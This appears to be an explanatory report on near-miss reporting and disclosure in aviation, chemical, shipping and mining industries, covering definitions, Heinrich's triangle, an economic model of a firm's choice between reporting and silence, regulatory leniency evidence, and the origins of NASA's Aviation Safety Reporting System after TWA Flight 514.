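# Voluntary and mandatory disclosure of near-misses in high-hazard industries

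## What a near-miss is and whom a firm can tell

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Airlines, nuclear plants, chemical works and shipping companies have many more near-misses than accidents, and regulators and firms in all four industries run schemes to collect reports of them. An explosion becomes public within minutes, but if an operator prevents one, the people on that shift may be the only ones who know. Others can then learn from it only if the firm or someone inside it discloses it. Developers of AI systems now face the same question of what to disclose and to whom.

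Reporting means telling a regulator or another body whose job is to receive accounts of near-misses. Disclosure is broader and includes telling anyone outside the firm, whether the regulator, the people the event put at risk, other firms or the public. Reporting is mandatory where the law requires it after a defined event and penalizes failure to report. It is voluntary where the firm or the employee may lawfully choose not to report.

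### Hazard, incident, near-miss, accident

Suppose a pump at a chemical plant feeds flammable liquid into a tank through a valve that should shut when the tank is full. One night the valve sticks open. An operator sees the level still climbing and closes the valve by hand, with a few centimetres to spare.

The flammable liquid is the hazard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs safety reporting in civil aviation, defines a hazard as a situation or an object with the potential to cause death, injury or damage. The valve sticking is an incident, meaning any unplanned event that matters for safety, whether or not it does harm. If the tank had overflowed and the vapour had caught fire, the plant would have had an accident. Because the operator got there in time, it had a near-miss. Not all laws use these terms. The aviation regulation's widest term is "occurrence",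 which includes accidents.

Now suppose that the handwheel was hot and the operator burned a palm on it. This was an accident for the operator but a near-miss for the people living next to the plant, because the fire that could have reached them never started. If the plant records only a burned hand, people reading the records won't learn about the fire that almost happened. An event is therefore a near-miss only in relation to a particular harm, and a scheme has to specify which harm it means. *The use of near misses in maritime safety management*, a master's dissertation (Wang, 2006), gives a simpler example from shipping. A rope breaks under a sailor who is painting a ship's hull, and it breaks in the same way whether he falls and a lifebelt saves him from harm or he falls into the water without one.

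People also disagree about how near a near-miss has to be. Wang contrasts a narrow definition by the safety researcher van der Schaaf, which requires that someone or something caught and corrected the failure, with a broad one by Tamuz, which counts every operational disturbance as an opportunity to improve. Read strictly, the narrow definition excludes a tank that overflowed but by luck didn't ignite, because nobody corrected anything. The broad definition includes even a valve that closes a little slowly. Using it catches problems early but can also overwhelm the people who read the reports with trivia. ASTM International, a standards body, notes in its current guide for shipping that the industry has never consistently applied one definition.

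AI laws differ on whether near-misses count as incidents at all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that most policy definitions, including those of the EU's AI Act and the OECD, require that harm has happened. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" also covers some events that only raise the risk of harm. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the OECD found the same disagreement across regulations and databases.

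### Why near-misses are worth collecting, and the trouble with ratios

The main reason to collect near-miss reports is that near-misses are more common than accidents, so engineers have more events to count. A plant may go twenty years without a fire, while its valves stick every few months. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a book chapter that surveys schemes in several industries, adds that near-misses help to explain why accidents do not happen. A report on the stuck valve would record which safeguard failed (the automatic closing) and which one worked (an operator watching the level). Such reports are also cheap. The chapter cites an estimate that the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States spent about $3 million a year on some 30,000 reports, or roughly $100 each.

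The numerical argument is best known as a triangle. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of accident prevention, estimated that out of 330 accidents, a term he also used for events that hurt nobody, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major or lost-time injury. Generations of safety managers inferred that reducing the small events would reduce the serious ones in proportion.

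Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, went through all four editions of Heinrich's book and found little support for the ratio. Nobody has located the underlying data, and even a co-author of the posthumous fifth edition had only the earlier editions to work from. The claim also changed between editions without explanation. In the first edition the 330 accidents "all have the same cause", in the second they are "similar", and by the third they involve the same person. The fourth edition, 28 years after the first, says the ratio came from over 5,000 cases. Manuele calculates that this would have required files on more than 4,500 events in which nobody was hurt, which firms in the 1920s rarely kept. He also notes that Heinrich counted any case reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner as a "major injury", so the 1 at the top of the triangle is usually far less serious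 than a death. The ratio is often misquoted. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, for example, gives it as one accident to thirty major injuries to 300 near-misses.

Manuele's evidence against the inference matters more than the missing files. US workers' compensation claims of every size fell between 1999 and 2003, but claims for serious injuries (above $50,000) fell only about a fifth as much as claims for small ones (under $2,000).

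Ratios from other sources differ from Heinrich's and from each other. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites an estimate of about 7,700 near-misses for each serious medical accident. US rail figures for 1997 to 2000, reproduced in *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, show 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries among the railways' own workers on duty, or one death to 284 injuries. Contractors had 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries, or one to 47 (the chapter prints 77, which does not match its own counts). Contractors may do deadlier work, or they may be less likely to report minor injuries. Any ratio based on reports depends on both the danger and people's willingness to report, and the two cannot be separated from the ratio alone.

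The largest test of the triangle partly supports it. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used records from more than 25,000 US mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether events at a mine in one year were associated with a death there in the next. Each additional reportable event without injury was associated with 8% higher odds of a fatal accident the following year, or 2% higher after adjusting for hours worked and injuries. Each permanently disabling injury was associated with odds 6.6 times as high, or 1.37 times as high after the same adjustment. Less severe injuries had no significant effect after adjustment. Yorio and Moore concluded that a fixed ratio is "not realistic".

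These are associations, and a mine with a bad roof may have both more near-misses and more deaths without its managers learning anything new about one from the other. The near-misses were also a special kind, drawn from a set list of dangerous events that US mines must report. About three quarters of the 22,140 events that hurt nobody were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, any of which might have killed someone standing underneath. Even Manuele, who scorns the triangle, accepts that frequent accidents may predict serious ones where a high energy source is present.

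It is still unclear whether small events and large ones have the same causes. Van der Schaaf's early data from the Dutch chemical industry suggested that they do. Wright's analysis of 165 confidential reports from Scottish railways cast doubt on this. Technical faults made up 20.7% of the causes of near-misses but only 1.3% of the causes of "unsafe acts", such as a driver carrying out a braking test incorrectly. Wright's comparison did not include accidents, however, so it is only indirect evidence about their causes. Yorio and Moore cite published findings on both sides. The evidence supports collecting near-misses that could have killed someone and studying each one, but it does not support using the number of small events to measure a firm's safety.

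### Four routes out of the control room

An employee can tell the firm about the stuck valve, and the firm can tell the regulator, other firms, or the public.

Staff never tell the firm about many near-misses, so it cannot disclose them to others. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* describes a survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China, of whom 1,551 had seen at least one near-miss in the previous twelve months. Only 478 of those 1,551 nurses (30.8%) had formally reported one.

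A scheme can make disclosure mandatory at one stage and voluntary at another. Under the European Union's aviation regulation, pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and some other staff must report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours, normally to their employer, which then has 72 hours to report to the authority. Employees may choose whether to report anything outside the list. If they do, and the event may involve an actual or potential risk to aviation safety, the firm must pass the details to the authority. For the public, the regulation's preamble provides for aggregated information on trends. Only parties in a position to improve aviation safety may request access to certain details in the central European database.

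US chemical law instead makes investigation compulsory. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incident investigation* (1996) requires a plant's owner or operator to investigate any event that "could reasonably have resulted in" a catastrophic release, and to begin within 48 hours. The firm must write a report, review it with the staff whose work it affects and keep it for five years. The section doesn't require the firm to send the report to the regulator, so even if the stuck valve met the definition, people outside the plant might never read the report on it.

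Sharing near-misses between firms depends heavily on goodwill and on practical matters such as data formats. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* describes how Boeing persuaded airlines to share maintenance data and then had to translate between the formats each airline had built. A European network for passing on confidential aviation reports opened in 1992 and closed in 1999 because parts of the industry did not support it. Firms also have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose a near-miss to anyone outside.

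### What protects the person who reports

A confidential report differs from an anonymous one in that the recipient knows who wrote it but conceals the author's identity from everyone else. Anonymity offers stronger protection, but investigators cannot ask the author follow-up questions and have trouble identifying invented reports. In the confidential scheme behind Wright's railway data, investigators interviewed the author away from the workplace, returned the original form without keeping a copy, typed up a record and did a preliminary analysis of it. They removed all identifying details before passing the report on for further analysis. Managers saw only anonymised reports, issued every three months.

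What the recipient removes from a report matters a good deal to the firm. The European Union's regulation distinguishes "disidentified" information, which has had names and other personal data removed, from "anonymisation", which also removes the organisation's name and anything else that could identify the reporter. A disidentified account protects the operator who closed the valve, but the plant may still be easy to recognise.

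A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or removes penalties, within stated limits, for those who report. When the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed a worldwide exchange of safety data, its officials listed four fears that kept people from contributing: punishment by the employer or regulator, publication, criminal prosecution and civil lawsuits. They thought lawsuits were probably the most serious in the United States. A safe harbour may cover only one of the four. In Europe, the preamble to the aviation regulation rules out disciplinary, administrative or legal proceedings over unintended breaches that authorities learn of solely through a report. However, it makes an exception for national criminal law and leaves third parties free to sue.

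Just culture is the principle that honest mistakes go unpunished while gross negligence and wilful violations do not. The European definition protects front-line staff for acts and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training". In *Reporting Near Misses* (2001), the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, instead invited governments to promote a "no-blame culture". That promise is easier for sailors to understand but harder to keep when, for example, someone was drunk on watch. Because just culture still allows punishment, someone must decide whether an act was a slip or recklessness, and this is often the employer, whose own decisions may have led to the slip. When the European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years, it found that reports had increased in number and quality, but it named the just culture provisions as a particular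 difficulty. The principle also concerns individuals, so it covers how a plant should treat its operator but not how a regulator should treat a plant that comes forward.

### Five questions to ask of any scheme

1. What triggers a report? The reporting trigger is the legal definition of the event that starts the duty. If it requires actual harm, the stuck valve falls outside it. If it covers what might have happened, somebody has to judge how close the tank came to overflowing, and that somebody usually works for the firm.

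2. Who receives it? A regulator can order repairs across a whole industry and can also impose fines. A body without enforcement powers may hear more and be able to do less about it.

3. What protects the reporter? The answer can differ sharply between the employee who tells the firm and the firm that tells the regulator.

4. Who else could detect the event? Independent detection is the chance that someone outside the firm learns of it without the firm's help. When two aircraft pass too close, a controller may see it on radar whether or not either crew speaks up. A valve that an operator closes by hand leaves no trace beyond the fence, and a penalty for silence has little force where nobody would notice the silence.

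5. Who investigates? Under the US chemical rule the firm assembles its own team. Aviation keeps the airline, the regulator and the accident investigator in separate institutions, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that without this separation operators tend to suppress reports or regulators to politicise them. The paper asserts this more than it demonstrates it. The worry behind it is still easy to see in the case of the valve, where a regulator that had approved the tank's design would be judging its own approval.

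## Why a firm may keep a near-miss to itself

After the night of the stuck valve, the plant's manager knows how close the tank came to overflowing, and nobody outside the fence does. She can tell the regulator or say nothing. Suppose for the moment that she cares only about what each choice costs the firm. If she reports, the firm pays some costs for certain. If she stays silent, it pays nothing unless someone else finds out, and then it may pay a great deal. On this reasoning the firm reports when

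R + D < q(F + H)

R is the penalty the regulator imposes after a report. D is every other cost of reporting, including bad publicity, lawsuits and whatever competitors gain from the news. On the right-hand side, q is the chance of independent detection, F is the penalty if the regulator discovers a hidden event, and H is the cost of publicity and lawsuits after that discovery.

### A worked example

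The figures here are invented. The regulator offers full immunity from fines to firms that report, so R is zero. Publicity and lawsuits cost the firm $3 million whether the firm or somebody else reveals the event, so D and H are both $3 million. The penalty for a hidden event is $20 million, and the chance of detection is 5%. Reporting then costs $3 million, while silence costs on average 5% of $23 million, or $1.15 million. The firm therefore stays silent despite the offer of immunity.

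The table changes one thing at a time from that starting case.

| Case | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $3m | 5% of $23m = $1.15m | Silence |
| A further $30m penalty for concealment | $3m | 5% of $53m = $2.65m | Silence |
| Chance of detection rises to 20% | $3m | 20% of $23m = $4.6m | Reporting |
| Confidentiality cuts D to $0.5m | $0.5m | 5% of $23m = $1.15m | Reporting |

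The extra penalty for concealment has little effect because the firm has only a 5% chance of paying it. The penalty would have to exceed $37 million before reporting became cheaper than concealment. If the chance of detection were 1%, it would have to be about $297 million, which many firms could not pay. Raising the chance of detection is more effective, since it only has to rise from 5% to just over 13%. Confidentiality works because it reduces the only cost of reporting that immunity doesn't remove.

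Immunity alone could be enough to make the firm report if publicity cost it little. If D and H are equal and everything else is as in the starting case, the firm reports as long as each is below about $1.05 million. Values that low may be realistic for a faulty label on a drum, but are less realistic for a tank of flammable liquid next to a housing estate.

Few managers would do this calculation, and none of them knows q. But the rule helps compare proposals for reform, because any proposal that appeals to the firm's self-interest has to change at least one of the five quantities. For example, the limited immunity that US aviation gives to crews who report lowers R for the crew but doesn't change D for the airline.

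### How much leniency a low chance of detection requires

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses the legal part of this choice and leaves out publicity. In its model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act. An authority examines each person with probability p, at a cost for each examination, and anyone it catches pays a sanction s. Someone who admits the act before any examination pays a smaller sanction r and is not examined. People who have committed the act therefore admit it whenever r is no greater than p times s. The paper's p, s and r correspond to q, F and R in this report.

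Without self-reporting, a person commits the act if the benefit is at least ps, the probability of being caught times the sanction. If the authority sets r, the sanction for people who report themselves, equal to ps, the act costs the same on average, so just as many people commit it. But those people now come forward, which saves the authority the cost of examining them. They also know exactly what they will pay, which benefits them if they dislike risk.

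With a 5% chance of detection and a sanction of $20 million, r is $1 million, so the authority has to forgive 95% of the penalty. If the chance of detection were 50%, it would have to forgive only half. The reduction is s(1 − p), so the harder an offence is to detect, the closer the penalty for admitting it must come to zero. Kaplow and Shavell apply this to the police, who should offer a larger reduction for a confession the less evidence they have when it is made.

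Once publicity is counted again, the largest penalty at which the firm would still report is q(F + H) − D, which in the worked example is minus $1.85 million. The firm would not report even if the penalty were zero, so the regulator would have to pay it to come forward. Kaplow and Shavell suggest in a footnote that rewards could increase welfare further but are contrary to actual practice. Rewarding reports of near-misses would also give a plant a reason to have more of them, or to write up trivial ones.

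Full immunity has a drawback too, because it weakens deterrence. In the model, if r falls below ps, the act becomes cheaper and more people commit it. A plant that can report every stuck valve without penalty has less reason to maintain its valves. This objection is weaker for near-misses than for most offences, because a plant that neglects its valves may eventually have a fire and bear the full cost. Kaplow and Shavell count only the savings in enforcement and risk, apart from a remark that early word of a toxic spill may help limit the damage. They leave out what other plants could learn from a report, and including that benefit would justify more leniency than their formula gives.

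There is a case for leaving small events out, however, because somebody has to process each report. Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to include a fixed administrative cost for collecting a payment. Self-reporting then saves money only if the chance of detection, p, times the cost of an examination exceeds (1 − p) times that administrative cost. At a 5% chance of detection, an examination has to cost more than 19 times as much as handling a payment. A full inspection of a chemical plant might well cost that much. Kaplow and Shavell also give the example of drivers who make improper left turns, where they think the paperwork would cost too much for the harm involved.

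In a version of the model with several acts of differing seriousness, the best scheme is one in which the authority most often examines people who report nothing and never examines those who admit to the worst acts. Under such a scheme, a regulator of chemical plants would send the most inspectors to the sites that never report a near-miss. A regulator that treats a low count of near-misses as a sign of safety instead sends the fewest inspectors to those sites.

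Kaplow and Shavell also give reasons why people stay silent in practice. The reduction in the penalty may be too small. People may underestimate the risk of being caught, or they may not realise that they have broken a rule, as when a firm doesn't know that the law regulates a chemical it uses. And some people know that detection is unlikely in their own circumstances.

Private knowledge of this kind is a serious problem for near-miss disclosure. The regulator has to set one penalty for everybody, based on an average chance of detection. The manager with the stuck valve knows that only one operator saw it, so her q may be 1% where the average is 5%. Under a penalty set for the average case, firms will disclose events that a neighbour or an inspector might have noticed anyway, but will tend to keep quiet about those that only they could have disclosed.

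### Investigating raises the chance of being caught

So far the manager has known what happened, but in practice she may know only that the tank was too full one night and have to investigate to find out why. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, point out that discovering a problem this way may make a regulator more likely to detect it too, or firms may at least believe so. For example, a disgruntled employee might pass the discovery on. An investigation also produces documents, and the people who carried it out now know the cause.

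In the invented example, suppose that an investigation raises the chance of detection from 5% to 20%. After investigating, the firm prefers to report, at a cost of $3 million. If it never investigates, its expected cost stays at $1.15 million. Investigating therefore costs an extra $1.85 million, before counting the investigators' time or any savings from repairing the valve. A manager who foresees this may attribute the near-miss to a slightly overfull tank and not investigate further.

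This complicates the table's advice to raise q. Radar, outside inspectors and sensors that transmit to the regulator raise the chance of detection whether or not the firm investigates, so they do not discourage it from investigating, but seizing its investigation files does. One remedy in the economic literature is to make the fine depend on how hard the firm looked for the problem. Since a regulator often cannot observe effort, it would have to rely on signs such as whether the firm disclosed the violation and what it did to correct it. The US chemical rule instead directly requires the firm to investigate.

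### What happened when a regulator cut its penalties

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried leniency on a large scale. Under its Audit Policy, which began in 1995, a facility that finds, promptly discloses and corrects a violation of environmental law can have the part of the fine that reflects the violation's seriousness waived or reduced by 75%. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) describes the promise about criminal cases as looser, an assurance that the EPA will not refer a disclosed case for prosecution.

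Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Many were paperwork failures, such as not reporting toxic chemical emissions or not labelling hazardous materials properly. Others, such as illegal shipments of hazardous waste and missing pollution-control equipment, had more direct consequences. In 2005, about 1,500 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities that the EPA regulated disclosed a violation. Nobody knows how many of the rest had one to disclose. The agency inspected or evaluated about 21,000 facilities that year, or 2%. State regulators also inspect plants, and a violation may last for years, so 2% is not an estimate of q, but it suggests that the 5% in the worked example is not unreasonably low.

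The policy is an imperfect guide to near-misses because it concerns violations, including ones that came nowhere near hurting anyone, and a near-miss may not break any rule. It also excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm or "may have presented an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. The endangerment exclusion could apply to the stuck valve. The EPA may have good reasons to refuse leniency in such cases, but those are also the cases other plants could learn most from. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that firms do not disclose their significant violations because the policy is a bad deal for them.

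An earlier study by Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if a regulator had recently inspected them, had taken enforcement action against them or had targeted them in a special compliance programme. In one such programme, the EPA sent small steel mills a letter inviting them to disclose violations before it and the states increased inspections. The letter combined a lower R with the prospect of a higher q, which under the rule should work better than leniency alone. Stretesky and Gabriel (2005) found a similar pattern under the Clean Air Act, where companies in heavily inspected industries and regions were more likely to disclose violations than to have regulators uncover them.

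The evidence is mixed. Stretesky's case-control study, *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, compared the histories of companies that had used the policy with those of companies that had not, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions increased a company's use of it. The results may differ because Short and Toffel studied facilities while Stretesky studied companies, and an inspection that alarms one plant may have little effect on the rest of a large firm. The facility-level association may also overstate the effect, because regulators tend to inspect places they already suspect, and those places have more to disclose.

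In their 2007 paper, Toffel and Short examined what happened after firms made disclosures, again under the Clean Air Act. Firms hope that disclosing will earn them an "inspection holiday", although the EPA does not promise one. They found that regulators did reduce their scrutiny of facilities that had disclosed, especially those with good compliance records beforehand. Disclosure therefore most benefited the firms that regulators already trusted, which may not be the ones withholding the most dangerous information.

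Suspending inspections after a firm reports a near-miss works like a further reduction in R, what the firm loses by reporting. It also fits Kaplow and Shavell's advice to inspect firms that stay silent more than firms that report. But it lowers q, the chance that the regulator discovers an unreported event, so the firm can more safely keep the plant's next near-miss to itself.

Toffel and Short also found that facilities which disclosed went on to have better compliance records. This may mean that firms with working internal audits both disclose more and break fewer rules, which is what the EPA hoped for. But Toffel and Short also raise the possibility that the records improve because inspectors, out of goodwill, cite fewer violations on their next visit. Even so, the studies give some support to the view that firms come forward when they fear being caught, though they provide much less evidence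 about events that nobody else could have detected.

### When the news does not reach the manager

The firm can apply the rule only to near-misses that its managers hear about. In *Prevent or Report?*, Bakshi and Peura (2022) model a managing firm that usually cannot observe near-misses itself and relies on a contractor to report them. The same contractor is responsible for preventing near-misses by keeping the process safe. Bakshi and Peura aim to explain why the contractor may not report near-misses even though the firm wants it to.

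Suppose a contractor maintains the valve. A report that the valve stuck is also evidence that the contractor did the job badly. A bonus for a year without near-misses would reward the contractor for hiding them, but forgiving everything the contractor reports would weaken its reason to grease the valve. The plant has to choose how much prevention to give up for how much reporting, and it may decide that the reports are not worth the lost prevention. A regulator that both punishes firms for poor maintenance and asks them for reports faces much the same difficulty.

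People sometimes don't report a near-miss to their superiors because they see it as a success, rather than because they fear a penalty. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people see near-misses this way in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked business students, NASA staff and aerospace contractors to judge a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a review and had not looked into a possible design flaw. These decisions were the same for all participants, but the outcome varied. Some read that the mission went well, some that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be, and some that the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near-miss as after the success.

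In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover on through a severe storm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Half learned that the rover had come through several earlier storms undamaged. About three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the rest.

That is a very large difference, though some of it may be reasonable. A rover with a 40% chance of failure in each storm would survive three storms only about one time in five, so a participant could sensibly conclude from its record that 40% was too high. The participants' judgements of the manager are harder to defend, because they knew that luck had saved the spacecraft. Both experiments used imaginary decisions, and an engineer whose own plant nearly burned may react more strongly than someone reading about a made-up case.

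How people describe a near-miss seems to matter too. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they understood a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions when they understood it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

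If a plant manager concludes from a near-miss that the operator coped and the system works, she sees nothing to report, so she does not weigh the consequences of reporting against those of staying silent. A higher penalty or better immunity will not change that. A reporting trigger based on a physical event, such as liquid rising above a marked level in the tank, might lead her to report, because she would not have to judge how close the tank came to disaster.

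### What may be different in a young industry

Pilots and nuclear engineers have had decades to settle what counts as a near-miss and who should hear about it. There are at least five reasons to expect firms in a younger industry to disclose less. These reasons are hypotheses, which can be tested against the histories of aviation, nuclear power, chemicals, shipping and AI.

A firm risks less by staying silent when there is no agreed definition of a reportable event, because it can argue later that the event did not count. An honest firm may also not know that it has something to report. If this is right, a list of concrete reportable events should bring in more reports even when penalties stay the same.

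A young industry may also have no independent investigator. This lowers q, because nobody outside the firm has the skill or the legal power to reconstruct what happened. It may also raise D, because without an investigator's published findings the firm has no authoritative account to point to. Journalists, litigants and competitors supply their own accounts, and people may believe the most alarming one.

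Competition could discourage disclosure more where a few firms are racing to build the same thing. A near-miss report may reveal a firm's methods, delay its product or give customers a reason to switch. Airlines compete too, but many fly the same aircraft, so when one finds a fault, the others have it too. Firms would therefore probably share news about equipment they buy sooner than news about their own designs.

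Fear of strict rules would add another large item to D. In an industry that is already heavily regulated, one more near-miss is unlikely to change the law, but where legislators are still deciding whether to regulate, a single vivid story could lead to rules that cost the firm money for years. The prospect of regulation can also encourage disclosure. A firm that thinks regulation is coming anyway may want to appear trustworthy when officials write the rules, and a firm with better safeguards than its competitors may welcome rules that would cost those competitors more.

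Finally, the regulator may be unable to use the report. It may have no engineers who understand the report, no other reports to compare it with and no power to order a repair. Reporting then burdens the firm without making anyone safer. Staff who never hear what became of their reports may stop sending them, so one would expect reporting to decline in schemes that give no feedback.

A firm also has a strong interest in reporting a near-miss. When one firm has an accident, customers, insurers and legislators often hold it against the whole industry, so each firm gains if the others avoid accidents. A report may help them do so. If B is the value of that gain to the reporting firm, the rule becomes R + D < q(F + H) + B.

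In the starting case of the worked example, B has to exceed $1.85 million for the firm to report the near-miss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a major accident anywhere would cost each firm in the industry $500 million. The report would then have to reduce the chance of such an accident by about 0.4 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from a report about one stuck valve, but perhaps not from one about a flaw that every plant shares.

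A near-miss report benefits every firm in the industry, but the reporting firm alone bears the cost. If there are five firms and a report is worth $1 million to each, the industry gains $5 million from a report that costs $3 million. The reporting firm, however, compares its $3 million cost with $1.15 million plus its own $1 million, and stays silent. All five firms would be better off if they all reported, but each would do better still if only the other four did.

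This problem may be easier to solve when an industry has few firms, even if they compete fiercely. Each firm bears a larger share of the damage to the industry's reputation and can notice which others listen without contributing. The firms can then put pressure on those others, as nuclear plant operators have done.

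## Aviation: TWA Flight 514 and confidential reporting by crews

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia and told their company, which warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, on 1 December, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 hit the same mountain after its crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. The accident led to the confidential system that American pilots now use to report their errors.

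### The descent to 1,800 feet

Flight 514 was bound for Washington National Airport but diverted to Dulles because of strong crosswinds at National. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed what followed in its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975).

The controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were still 44 nautical miles out and in cloud, and gave them no minimum altitude. The captain took the clearance as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet, a height that was right only for a later part of the approach. The side view on his chart showed the 1,800 feet but left out Round Hill, an earlier point on the route. The view from above gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one leg leading to Round Hill. The captain noticed that figure and discussed it with his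 crew, then decided that it didn't apply because they were not on that leg. The aircraft descended slightly below 1,800 feet and struck the slope at about 1,670 feet.

The crew believed a controller who had them on radar would clear them only once no high ground lay ahead, while the controller thought the crew were responsible for avoiding the ground. The NTSB named the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause, but it attributed that decision to unclear procedures at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control. About half an hour before the crash, another crew with a similar clearance asked the controller for the minimum altitude. He gave it and offered radar guidance, and they landed safely.

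### What United knew and whom it told

The NTSB did not name the airline in the October near-miss, but Flight Safety Foundation, quoting a NASA newsletter, identifies it as United. In January 1974 United had started a programme that let pilots report safety problems anonymously. It promised not to punish them for what they reported and not to volunteer information that would identify them to outsiders.

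After landing, the October crew worked out that they had descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles from the Dulles radio beacon, before reaching Round Hill. Their captain had also thought that the clearance allowed it. United looked into the report and contacted FAA staff in the Dulles tower. Its representative came away believing that controllers would in future issue this clearance at about 30 nautical miles and watch the flights on radar when they had time. United also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. It therefore saw no need to make recommendations to the FAA or change its own procedures, but it did send every crew a notice reminding them that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own and that they should check the other minimum altitudes before descending.

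NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) attributes the accident to the lack of any system for passing such a warning to other airlines. That is true, and the NTSB heard testimony that pilots and controllers also kept unsafe conditions to themselves for fear of punishment. But TWA itself and the US Air Force had both told the FAA that pilots could misread "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend without restriction. FAA witnesses testified that they knew of no potential misunderstanding, but the NTSB did not accept this. It listed the agency's failure to act on a problem it had known about for several years as a contributing factor.

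Accounts differ on how much United told the FAA. AOPA, the private pilots' association, reports that Linda Connell, a long-serving director of the NASA reporting system, said United had told the FAA about its crews' confusion and the agency had replied that it didn't know what to do with the information. The NTSB recorded only the contact with the tower.

United's notice might have saved Flight 514, because it reminded crews that they had to determine a safe altitude themselves, and the captain believed the opposite. Its reminder to check other altitudes might not have helped, since he had looked at the 3,400-foot altitude and dismissed it. A clearance that included a minimum altitude would have protected every crew, whether or not they had read a notice, and only the FAA could require its controllers to include one.

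### Why the FAA handed its programme to NASA

The FAA opened an Aviation Safety Reporting Program in May 1975 and invited pilots, controllers and anyone else to report hazards. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA. The FAA was asking pilots to report their mistakes, but it could also fine them or suspend their licences. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports and proposed NASA. The FAA later agreed that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

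According to Aviation Safety, a magazine for pilots, a draft agreement making NASA the intermediary existed by August 1975. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for most of it, but NASA receives the reports and has no power to punish anyone.

### From filing to publication

A pilot who climbs 400 feet above the altitude a controller assigned must file a report with NASA within ten days to get full protection under FAA rules. The FAA then may not use the report as evidence against her. If it learns of the error in some other way, such as from radar, it may still record a violation but will waive the fine or suspension.

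The waiver does not cover deliberate acts, so a pilot who flew too low on purpose can't escape a penalty by filing a report. Neither protection extends to accidents or crimes, so the system protects people who report near-misses but not people who report crashes.

A review of reporting systems published by the National Academies describes how NASA handles each report it receives. An analyst, often a former pilot or controller, first reads the report for any hazard that needs quick action, and NASA issues an alert if the analyst finds one. The analyst links the report to any others about the same event, assigns it to a few categories, and telephones the person who filed it if something is unclear. The analyst then removes the name and any other identifying details, since a small airfield and a rare type of aircraft might identify a pilot just as well. After a colleague checks the result, NASA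 enters it in the database and destroys the original, so nobody can ask the person who filed it any further questions.

NASA sends its alerts to organisations that can fix the problem, but it cannot make them do so. In February 2026 it issued 36 alerts, 13 of them about airports or their procedures. It also publishes a selection of reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter. NASA says the system contributed considerably to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. It acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. Railways, hospitals and fire services have copied the model, and some people now propose it for AI developers.

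### Eleven thousand reports a month

Use of the system has grown greatly. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) records a rise from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year. There were about 49,000 in 2009 and an average of 11,000 a month in 2025, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots.

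Reports came in almost three times as fast in 2025 as in 2009. Like the ratios behind Heinrich's triangle, such figures depend on people's willingness to report as well as on the danger, and that willingness can change quickly. Controllers once filed about 1% of the reports, which the National Academies review attributes to their having weaker protection than pilots. In 2008 the FAA gave controllers their own programme, with broad immunity and a box to tick to send a copy to NASA, and their share rose to nearly 12%. The most likely explanation is that reporting had become safer and easier, since controllers can hardly have begun making so many more mistakes. In February 2026 their share was 3%.

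The waiver probably also skews the reports towards errors that the pilot thinks a controller noticed. NASA warns in its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports.

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. Reports to a separate programme for business aviation dropped in 2025. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which published the figures, suggested better safety and seasonal effects as possible reasons, but cautioned that fewer employees might have taken part.

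### The collision over the Potomac

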